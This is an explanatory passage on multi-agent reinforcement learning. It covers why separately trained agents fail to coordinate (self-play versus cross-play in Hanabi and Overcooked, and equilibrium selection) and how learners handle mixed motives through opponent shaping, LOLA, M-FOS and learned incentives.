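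| Sequential updates (HAPPO, HATRPO) | One shared reward | Same rule, in an agreed order | Joint information for the critic, and changes in earlier agents' policies | Usually fixed by the critic's input |
| Independent policy gradients | One shared reward | Same rule at the same time, or the guarantee lapses | Own history and the shared reward | Can vary |
| Networked learning | Average of private rewards | Same rule, with regular averaging | State, all actions and neighbours' critic weights | Fixed, though links may change |
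| Federated learning | One shared model | Same model, in common rounds | Participants' parameters | Can vary |

All these families except federated learning also assume that agents trained together will act together. Hu and colleagues make a related criticism of networked methods, which avoid a central controller but still assume access to the whole population during training.

### When one owner runs everything

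For a warehouse fleet with a single owner, the full-control assumption is true. The owner chooses the reward, trains all the robots in one simulator, installs the finished policies together and keeps other companies' robots out of the building. Giving up any of this control would bring no benefit and could make the robots perform worse, because training would lose information or the ability to coordinate updates. The same is true of any product whose agents all come from one developer and never interact with another developer's agents. Hu and colleagues do not expect every method to work in every setting, but they ask researchers to state which assumptions a method needs and which it can do without.

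A single owner can still break parts of the assumption by accident. If the owner installs new policies on half the fleet first, robots with policies from two training runs will share the corridors. If a robot breaks down, the team is smaller than it was in training. But the owner can prevent the first problem by updating all the robots at once, and prepare for the second by training with teams of different sizes. A car company has the same control over its own cars, but as Wang and colleagues point out, those cars must also cooperate with cars from another company.

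## Why do agents trained separately for the same goal fail together?

Suppose companies A and B both reward their warehouse robots for the team's deliveries, and each trains a complete team in its own simulator, using the same algorithm. A warehouse then pairs one robot from each company. The goal is the same as in training, and the only difference is that these two robots have never trained together. In experiments of this kind, mixed teams often score far below either original team, and sometimes below a team that does nothing.

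### Self-play and cross-play scores

Let J(π¹, π²) be the expected return of a two-agent team in which π¹ is the first agent's policy and π² the second's. Training run A produces the policies π_A¹ and π_A², and run B produces π_B¹ and π_B². The self-play score of run A is the return of the team that trained together:

SP(A) = J(π_A¹, π_A²)

The cross-play score averages the two ways of mixing the runs:

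XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(π_A¹, π_B²) + J(π_B¹, π_A²) ]

Suppose that in run A of the corridor game, robot 1 learns to enter and robot 2 learns to wait, while in run B they learn the reverse. Both runs have a self-play score of 2 because exactly one robot enters. When robot 1 from run A is paired with robot 2 from run B, both enter and get −1. When the other two robots are paired, both wait and get 0. The cross-play score is the average of these two scores, −0.5.

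Researchers usually train S runs of one program that differ only in the random seed, which determines the networks' starting weights and the chance events during training. They then pair every run with every other. The average cross-play score is

1 / (S(S − 1)) · Σ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²), summed over all i ≠ j

In larger teams, each member can come from a different run. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field judges zero-shot coordination, meaning cooperation with a separately trained partner without joint practice, by the gap between average self-play and average cross-play. A large gap means that agents rely on habits they formed with their own partners. A small gap is necessary but not sufficient, because two runs of one program are much more alike than agents built by two companies.

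### The Cat and Dog game

A small game shows how two perfectly trained teams can fail when mixed. Alice sees an animal, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability. Bob is behind a wall and tries to guess which it is. The team gets 10 points if he guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. In the version used in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026), Alice can turn a light on or leave it off with no effect on the score, remove the wall and lose the team 5 points, or end the game and gain it 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which gives the team 0.5 points.

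A team does best by using the light as a code. "On" can mean cat and "off" dog, or the reverse, and either code earns 10 every time. Such a code is a convention, one of several equally good ways of acting together, and it works only if everyone uses the same one. If two separate training runs each settle on a code at random, the codes will match half the time.

| Plan | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run, on average |
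|---|---|---|
| Alice uses the light, Bob guesses | 10 | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 |
| Alice removes the wall, Bob names the animal | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 | 1 |

If Alice believes that Bob shares her code with probability q, using the light earns her 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average. That exceeds the 5 from removing the wall only if q is above 0.75. With a stranger, q is one half, so Alice should remove the wall. If she uses the light anyway, a stranger in Bob's place should decline to guess, since declining earns 0.5 and guessing earns an average of 0.

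The number of possible codes grows with the number of signals. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice uses one of four letters to tell Bob a number from 1 to 4. A right guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. There are 4! = 24 perfect codes, and two codes picked at random agree on one of the four numbers on average. If Alice and Bob come from different pairs and keep to their own codes, they therefore average 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points per round, while each original pair earns 1. Bob could work out a stranger's code during play, because the game lasts 16 rounds and he learns the true number after each, but training with only one partner does not reward him for learning to do this.

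### How a run settles on a convention

Suppose Alice always uses the light and Bob always guesses. Let a describe which code Alice leans towards, where 1 means always "on for cat", −1 means always "on for dog" and 0 means choosing at random. Let b describe Bob's reading of the light in the same way. Bob then guesses right with probability (1 + ab)/2, and the expected score is

J = 10ab

The slope of J is 10b for Alice and 10a for Bob, so each agent moves towards the code the other currently leans to. Suppose a starts at 0.10 and b at −0.04, and each agent moves by 0.01 times its slope. After one step, a is 0.096 and b is −0.03. Every step increases the sum a + b by a tenth and shrinks the difference a − b by a tenth, so after five steps Bob leans the same way as Alice, and eventually both reach 1. If the starting values had been −0.10 and 0.04, both would have reached −1. Which code the agents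 learn therefore depends only on their tiny starting biases, which depend on the random seed.

Once both agents reach 1, the team earns 10, the most the game allows, and training has nothing left to correct. The same is true of a run that ended at −1. Pairing an agent from one run with an agent from the other gives −10, but neither run's objective includes that pairing. Ni and colleagues make the general point that self-play maximises the return over the situations that jointly adapted partners produce, and that a partner from outside the run produces different ones.

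More training can make things worse. Early on, two runs might have leanings of 0.2 and −0.2. Each scores 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 with its own partner, and together they score −0.4. By the end of training, these scores are 10 and −10. A better learning algorithm doesn't solve the problem either. A weak learner that only learned to remove the wall would earn only 5 in self-play, but it would earn the same with a partner from another such run, whereas a stronger learner finds the light and gives up that safe option.

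Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the same conflict with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who pick among the nine match once in nine attempts and average about 0.11, so they should both pull the tenth lever, which stands out. Self-play steers agents away from that lever because, when both start by pulling at random, it averages only 0.09 while each of the others averages 0.1. In an experiment with 30 seeds, self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

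### Private codes in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards, but a player can spend a turn pointing out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or rank. Agents can give these hints extra meanings, just as Alice can with the light. Hu and colleagues trained 12 two-player teams with SAD, a leading Hanabi method at the time, using three seeds for each of four network designs. Every pairing then played 10,000 games. The teams averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one of the worst pairings, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". One bad run doesn't explain the low cross-play score, since leaving out the least compatible team raised it only to 3.02.

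The gap depends strongly on how the agents learn. One variant of SAD also trained agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable. These agents scored 24.09 in self-play and 17.65 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues think the extra task encouraged the agents to rely on the literal content of hints.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found an even larger effect from changing only the weight on a small bonus for keeping action choices random. This bonus is part of the objective in independent PPO, which they used to train the teams. The table compares a low weight (0.01) with a higher one (0.05, or 0.08 with five players). After training, the agents always took their most probable action.

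| Players | Self-play, low bonus | Cross-play, low bonus | Self-play, higher bonus | Cross-play, higher bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the low bonus, cross-play scores collapsed as the number of separately trained players grew. This drop didn't show in self-play scores, and a designer who used those scores to choose the setting would have picked the low bonus every time. The results also show that agents can train by self-play in Hanabi without developing private codes. But the higher bonus isn't a general solution. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

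Hu and colleagues also tested a self-play agent with 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. The pairs averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The players' limited skill explains only part of this, because the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so cross-play scores between runs of one program can greatly overstate how well an agent will do with people.

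### Cooking with people in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in five kitchen layouts. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. Some agents trained in self-play and others in a population where they practised with several partners. Carroll and colleagues first tested them with a stand-in for a human player, a network that imitated recorded human games. Both kinds of agent did very well with their own partners and much worse with the stand-in.

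Part of this drop could be due to the stand-in playing badly. To check, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in. It scored much higher with that partner than the self-play agents did, so better teamwork was possible. They also trained agents with a second imitation network, built from different human games, and these agents also outscored the self-play and population agents when paired with the stand-in.

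In the next test, 60 people each played all five layouts with one type of agent. Teams whose agent had practised with an imitation of human play scored significantly higher than the other teams. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and it was clear in only three of the layouts. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people adapted to the agents' odd habits, which the imitation network couldn't do. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited there for a person who was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in a particular direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

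### Unfamiliar situations can look like a clash of conventions

A self-play agent that waits at the wrong pot may have a different convention from its partner, or it may not know what to do because it has never seen the second pot in use. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, partly because a planning program that can handle any situation also did badly with the stand-in. But that program assumed its partner moved optimally, and they attributed much of its drop in performance to the stand-in moving more slowly. The planner's result therefore doesn't settle why the learned agents failed.

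*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates the two explanations with a variation on Cat and Dog. Alice must press one of several buttons, and each button lights one of its two bulbs depending on the animal. Odd-numbered bulbs always indicate one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other, so Bob can guess correctly with any partner without an agreed convention. Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed in cross-play, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

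Gessler and colleagues then looked for the same problem in the original Overcooked layouts. For each layout, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more from varied starting points. They let agents from different runs play together, recorded the situations that arose, and started later training episodes from those situations. The agents still practised only with their own partners, so they had no chance to agree on a common convention.

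| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play improved greatly in all three layouts that had a gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from unfamiliar situations. That is clear for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring it shrank only from 118 to 71, so conventions such as which way to walk may still matter there.

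In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents ignored the second pot. Agents from Gessler and colleagues' separate runs worked together perfectly in the same layout. If these agents also ignored the second pot, they would all have done so, and cross-play couldn't have revealed that people play differently.

The safe plan in Cat and Dog can also fail because it puts Bob in an unfamiliar situation. Removing the wall earns 5 only if Bob then names the animal he can see, and he may never have practised this if his training partner always used the light.

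### When the cooks must communicate

OvercookedV2, the new benchmark that Gessler and colleagues built, makes conventions matter more. The team must now cook a particular recipe, but in the new layouts only one cook can see which. Delivering the wrong dish can cost points, so scores can be negative. The six layouts come in three types:

- In Demo Cook, the informed cook can show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.
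- Grounded Coordination is a longer version of Cat and Dog. The informed cook can pay to press a button that displays the recipe to the other cook, or can invent a free signal.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but both cooks find out whether each delivery was correct and could use this to agree on signals as they play.

The table shows the average scores over ten runs.

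| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 60 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | −16 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 |

Varied starting points helped a lot in Demo Cook Simple but left cross-play below zero in the last four layouts. This fits the explanation that agents there failed because their signals clashed, which recordings of the games also support. Self-play agents signalled the recipe through actions such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With partners from other runs, they stopped working or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish.

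Cross-play scores vary widely between pairings. In Grounded Coordination Simple, their standard deviation is 124, probably because some runs happened to choose compatible signals. None of the training methods that Gessler and colleagues tried closed the gap. However, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that programs written by language models have since done much better in cross-play on all six layouts.

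Conventions can clash even when no agent has private information. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four agents, each of which saw everything, start in the middle of a small grid and spread out to four different goals. Independent PPO scored 990 in self-play and 77 in cross-play over ten seeds. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, so two runs that each settle on one at random will agree only 1 time in 24.

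### Weak agents and interchangeable partners

Agents can also score poorly in cross-play because they are bad at the task, after training that was unstable or stalled. Their self-play scores are then low too. A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores therefore doesn't by itself show that training succeeded, since agents that have learned nothing do equally badly with every partner.

Both possibilities appear in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025), a small study of teams in which two drones chase moving targets and two observers help find them. LeRoy and Kolb tested whether agents overfit to their teammates, learning habits that work only with their training partners. They trained teams with independent PPO and then, in each test episode, replaced a random member with an agent trained separately by a different algorithm. The average score was 125 with the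 original team and 129 with the newcomer. Another version, in which agents of the same type shared one network, scored −4 and 6. It also showed little gap, but only because it had never learned the task.

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that their independent learners had learned the game itself, and suggest that training alongside constantly changing teammates prevented private habits. The first conclusion is plausible for this game, but the evidence is weak. The scores had standard deviations above 140, which could hide a substantial drop, and three of the four team members were still original partners. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Hanabi, where independent PPO agents also trained alongside changing teammates but still developed incompatible codes. A simpler explanation is that the game requires few conventions, so any competent partner will do, as with the numbered bulbs. When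 an observer spots a target, nearby drones see it automatically, without needing a code.

### Choosing among equally good solutions

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) traces the failure to equilibrium selection, a long-standing problem in game theory. Each code in Cat and Dog is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches codes alone changes the score from 10 to −10. Self-play reliably finds one of these equilibria but gives designers working separately no way to choose the same one.

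Self-play works well in chess, Go and poker because, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal strategies are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one a training run finds. In a cooperative game, two strategies can each be optimal with their own partner but fail badly with each other. For example, if robots avoid collisions by swerving, and each run settles at random on left or right, robots from different runs will crash half the time.

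To study what designers could agree on in advance, Treutlein and colleagues define a label-free coordination game. Each designer receives the same task, but with the names of its states, actions and observations shuffled at random. Each trains a whole team using some learning algorithm and keeps one agent. The kept agents then play together once their policies have been translated back to the original names. For two designers with algorithms σ₁ and σ₂, the payoff is

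U(σ₁, σ₂) = E[ J(π_A¹, π_B²) ]

where the average runs over the shuffled names and the randomness of training. The problem is to find one algorithm σ to recommend to everybody, so that U(σ, σ) is as high as possible. In Cat and Dog, swapping the names "on" and "off" turns one code into the other, so no algorithm can reliably make both designers choose the same code. Removing the wall works under any names, which makes it the best plan here.

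Agents trained separately can fail together even when their training method rules out choices that depend on names, as Other-Play does. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game that has two levers and two rounds. The team gets 1 point in each round if the agents pull the same lever and loses 1 if they don't. After the first round, each agent sees what the other did. Without names to go by, the agents must start at random, which averages 0. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they can only choose at random again. With either rule, the team averages ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average is −0.5. Other-Play learned both rules about equally often, so agents from separate runs often clashed.

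The designers can solve this by also agreeing on a tie-breaking function, which gives every candidate policy a number. Each designer trains several candidates and keeps the one with the highest number. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this is optimal in the label-free game, and in their experiments it brought cross-play scores close to the best possible. Their function was a randomly initialised neural network, so all the designers had to agree on the same network and seed, even though the setting assumes they have no arbitrary agreements.

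Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the label-free game doesn't capture the real problem. They suggest a stricter requirement, under which designers may agree on the general idea of an algorithm but not on code, parameters or seeds. This would still allow a natural preference for simple rules, which could favour repeating a successful choice over switching. But they admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague, which makes the requirement hard to state formally.

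Wolski and colleagues tested whether implementation details matter. They made 22 versions of an Other-Play program for Yokai, varying details such as the network design, how the weights start out and how the learning rate changes. They trained each version with eight seeds and discarded the 11 versions that played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, agents from different runs of the same version scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Comparing seeds was therefore a good substitute for comparing programs in this case. But one research team made all the versions by varying known details of one algorithm in one game, and programs that companies write from scratch may differ in many more ways.

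## What changes when the other agents have their own goals and keep learning?

Two robots trained separately can fail together even though both are rewarded for the team's deliveries. Now suppose that each company earns money only from the boxes its own robot delivers. When the robots meet at the corridor, each can take turns (cooperate) or always drive in (defect). The first number in each cell is the payoff to company A's robot and the second is the payoff to company B's:

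| | B's robot cooperates | B's robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| A's robot cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's robot defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns a robot 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two robots that each maximise their own payoff will therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

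Training both robots on the summed payoff removes the dilemma. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is each robot's best action whatever the other does. Two robots from separate training runs would therefore both cooperate without needing a convention. But if company B trains its robot on its own payoff, that robot learns to defect and gets 5, while company A's cooperating robot gets 0. The summed payoff still favours cooperating for A's robot, because defecting would lower the sum from 5 to 2.

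### Why nobody can impose the sum

A trainer can make the sum of the agents' payoffs everyone's objective only if it can modify every agent. Company A can add Company B's payoff to its own robot's reward, but it can't change the reward of B's robot.

The companies could agree to train on the sum of their payoffs, but their choice of reward has the same structure as the game. If both train on the sum, each earns 3. If B secretly trains on its own payoff while A trains on the sum, B earns 5, and A has the same incentive. The agreement holds only if the companies can check each other's training or penalise a breach. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) rule out centralised training on a global reward for their setting in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, partly because self-interested parties may not adopt it.

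Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, expect such settings to be common because machines will often act for particular people while affecting others. They therefore want research on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems, to complement research on common goals. In one of their examples, a car in heavy traffic would let another car in only if the other committed to moving on instead of staying in the first car's lane. A shared reward would make that commitment unnecessary, but the two cars serve different passengers.

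Du and colleagues consider individual rewards easier to learn from, because an agent with its own reward doesn't have to work out which teammate earned it. But mixed-motive games are difficult because they have many poor equilibria.

### Social dilemmas that agents learn their way into

The prisoner's dilemma is one of several social dilemmas. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. In the definition that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use, a two-player game is a social dilemma if

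R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The condition T > R represents greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator, and P > S represents fear of being exploited. The corridor game has both. Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, has only greed. Stag Hunt has only fear, because both hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag gets nothing if the other goes after a hare.

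Cooperating in these games takes a single move, but a robot has to cooperate over many steps. Leibo and colleagues therefore studied games in which whole policies are cooperative or not. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. Firing earns no points directly, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

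Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network for 40 million steps. The agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When training changed how often they fired, they almost always fired more. Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful policies from environments with plenty of apples against aggressive ones from environments with few, and the resulting payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma. Aggression itself earned no reward, but it emerged because each agent was rewarded only for its own apples.

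In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and both earn a reward if they are close together when it is caught. This game also produced the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. But some changes to the set-up that encouraged cooperation in one game discouraged it in the other, so the payoff table alone doesn't predict what agents will learn.

### Learners that chase each other

Other agents' learning makes the environment non-stationary in a team too, but a team with one reward can at least settle down. With opposed goals, separate updates may never settle. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins a point from agent 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Let x describe agent 1's leaning, from 1 for always heads to −1 for always tails, and let y describe agent 2's. The expected scores are

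V₁ = xy and V₂ = −xy

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both agents choose at random. The slope of agent 1's score is y and that of agent 2's is −x. If each agent moves by 0.1 times its slope, the updates are

x ← x + 0.1y and y ← y − 0.1x

Suppose agent 1 starts with a slight preference for heads:

| Step | Agent 1's leaning x | Agent 2's leaning y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
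| 32 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| 47 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| 63 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Agent 2 moves towards tails to avoid a match, agent 1 follows, agent 2 switches to heads, and so on. After 63 steps agent 1 again prefers heads, more strongly than before. Each update multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, so the agents move away from the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow this drift, but the agents still circle the equilibrium.

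In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) saw this failure in a repeated version of the game, where agents could remember the previous round. Ordinary learners with exact gradients ended at the equilibrium in none of the 50 runs. Most finished with nearly deterministic strategies, which are easy to exploit.

The circling also makes stored experience misleading. Suppose agent 1 learns at step 32 from stored data on the previous 32 steps. Agent 2's leaning averages −0.14 in those data, so agent 1 learns to lean further towards tails. But agent 2 has just switched to heads and will stay there for about 30 steps, so agent 1 will lose more often. In a team whose policies are settling, old data gradually become accurate again, but here they are always out of date. Leibo and colleagues' agents continually discarded old data for this reason, although even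 recent data lag behind a rival that is changing.

### Allowing for the other agent's next update

An agent could instead predict how the other will learn and take advantage of it. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, does this. An ordinary learner improves its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the other agent's current policy weights θ₂. LOLA improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the return after the other agent's next update, which it assumes to be an ordinary gradient step:

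Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂

For small steps, this leads to the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to each agent's weights, and δ and η are step sizes. The first correction is the ordinary one. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in agent 2's policy would affect agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns.

In matching pennies, ∇₂V₁ is x and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is −1. With both step sizes at 0.1, agent 1's update becomes

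x ← x + 0.1y − 0.01x

The new term pulls agent 1 back towards random play, because agent 2 learns to exploit any bias towards one action. If both agents use LOLA, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% per step, instead of growing by about 0.5% as before. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, LOLA agents reached the equilibrium 98.8% of the time.

The extra term doesn't always favour cooperation. In a single round of the corridor game, B's robot gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so A's robot can reduce B's incentive to defect only by defecting more itself. If the robots play repeatedly, A's robot can make its next move depend on B's last one. Tit-for-tat, one such strategy, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, B's robot earns 30 points if it always cooperates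 and 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 if it always defects.

Foerster and colleagues used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is close to constant defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat.

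LOLA's formula requires the other agent's policy weights, return, learning rule and step size, which a rival company is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the policy from observed actions. In the game they used, Coin Game, each of two agents has its own colour. An agent gets a point for any coin it picks up, but loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's weights took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated policies the figure fell to about 60%, and ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. The estimate replaces only the weights, so LOLA still relies on assumptions about the other agent's learning rule, step size and return.

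A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which it can shape without having to adapt in return. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. In Chicken, a LOLA agent drives straight to try to make its opponent swerve. This works against ordinary learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in a version where a crash gives each driver −100.

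### Learning to shape without a model

That result comes from Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, who introduced a method that needs no model of the other agent's learning rule. Opponent shaping, in the words of *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), is "acting to manipulate the coplayer's learning dynamics". Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, learns to do this by trial and error in a larger game:

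1. Both agents start with new random policies and play an episode.
2. The other agent updates its policy by its own learning rule, whatever that is.
3. M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next episode.
4. After many such episodes (100 in the matrix games), M-FOS adjusts the way it chooses policies so as to raise its total reward over all of them.

Because the total covers many episodes, M-FOS can accept a loss now if it makes the other agent more useful later, whereas LOLA looks only one update ahead. The table shows the average scores per round in Lu and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues'.

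| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against an ordinary learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting outright. The learner scored −2.14, worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting, because it kept following a gradient that M-FOS kept changing.

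M-FOS's win over LOLA is less secure than the table suggests, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers and reported the better result for each pairing. With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02.

M-FOS also needs more access to the other agent than "model-free" suggests. In the matrix games, it sees the other agent's policy after every episode. In Coin Game, it sees only past play, and still scored 44.26 against a PPO learner's −24.62. But in both cases the other agent is reset to random weights at the start of every long game. Company A can't reset company B's robot thousands of times, so it would have to practise on a stand-in and hope that B's robot learns in a similar way.

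### Paying others to cooperate

Human institutions often change the payoffs instead, and agents can learn to do this too. In the corridor game, paying a robot slightly more than 2 each time it cooperates makes cooperating its better choice whatever the other robot does. Fining it the same amount for defecting has the same effect.

Yang and colleagues' method, learning to incentivise others (LIO), gives each agent an incentive function, a network that observes the others' actions and hands out rewards. A recipient j learns from its own reward plus everything it is given:

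rⱼ = rⱼ,env + Σ rᵢ→ⱼ, summed over all givers i ≠ j

After the recipients have updated their policies, the agents play again, and each giver checks how its own return has changed. It then adjusts the weights φᵢ of its incentive function along

Σ (∂θⱼ/∂φᵢ)ᵀ · ∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ, summed over all recipients j

The first factor measures how the incentive affects recipient j's new policy weights θⱼ, and the second measures how those weights affect the giver's return Jᵢ. The giver is separately penalised for handing out rewards.

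In Yang and colleagues' Escape Room, one agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but only if another agent loses 1 by pulling a lever. Ordinary independent learners never found this solution. Pairs of LIO agents learned that one should pull the lever and the other should reward it, and came close to the best possible total of 9. Giving ordinary learners a "give reward" action worked only in some runs, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes, so the giver sees no benefit in the current one. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward came close to that of a central controller trained on the joint reward.

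The standard version of LIO needs the recipients' weights and gradients. A decentralised version estimates their policies instead, but solved Escape Room more slowly. It still requires knowledge of the recipients' observations, actions and rewards, and that they learn by reinforcement learning. LIO also assumes that a recipient can't refuse a reward. This is a strong assumption between companies, because company A's rewards influence company B's robot only if B's training program counts them. Real money might work, since B's owner already wants it.

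The rewards can also come from a third party. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, add a planning agent that gives players rewards and fines to maximise their total payoff V. With an unlimited budget, it could pay each player the sum of the others' payoffs, which would recreate the shared reward of a team. The planner learns cheaper incentives by looking one update ahead, as LOLA does:

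∇ₚV ≈ Σ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV, summed over all players i

Here Vᵢ is player i's return including the planner's payments, and ηᵢ is that player's step size. The planner therefore needs each player's weights, gradients and step size, or an estimate of that player's policy. It also assumes that the players follow their gradients.

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner over 4,000 episodes of each game, then switched it off for another 4,000. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation at the end of each stage, averaged over ten runs.

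| Game | Without planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, so the players needed the planner's help only until they reached it. In the prisoner's dilemma, they went back to defecting once the planner was switched off, because it had changed their incentives but not their goals. Keeping it on required only small rewards and penalties, however. The planner first rewarded cooperation, which was rare, so it gave out little reward. Once cooperation was common, it switched to penalising defection, and the amount it gave out or took away fell towards zero.

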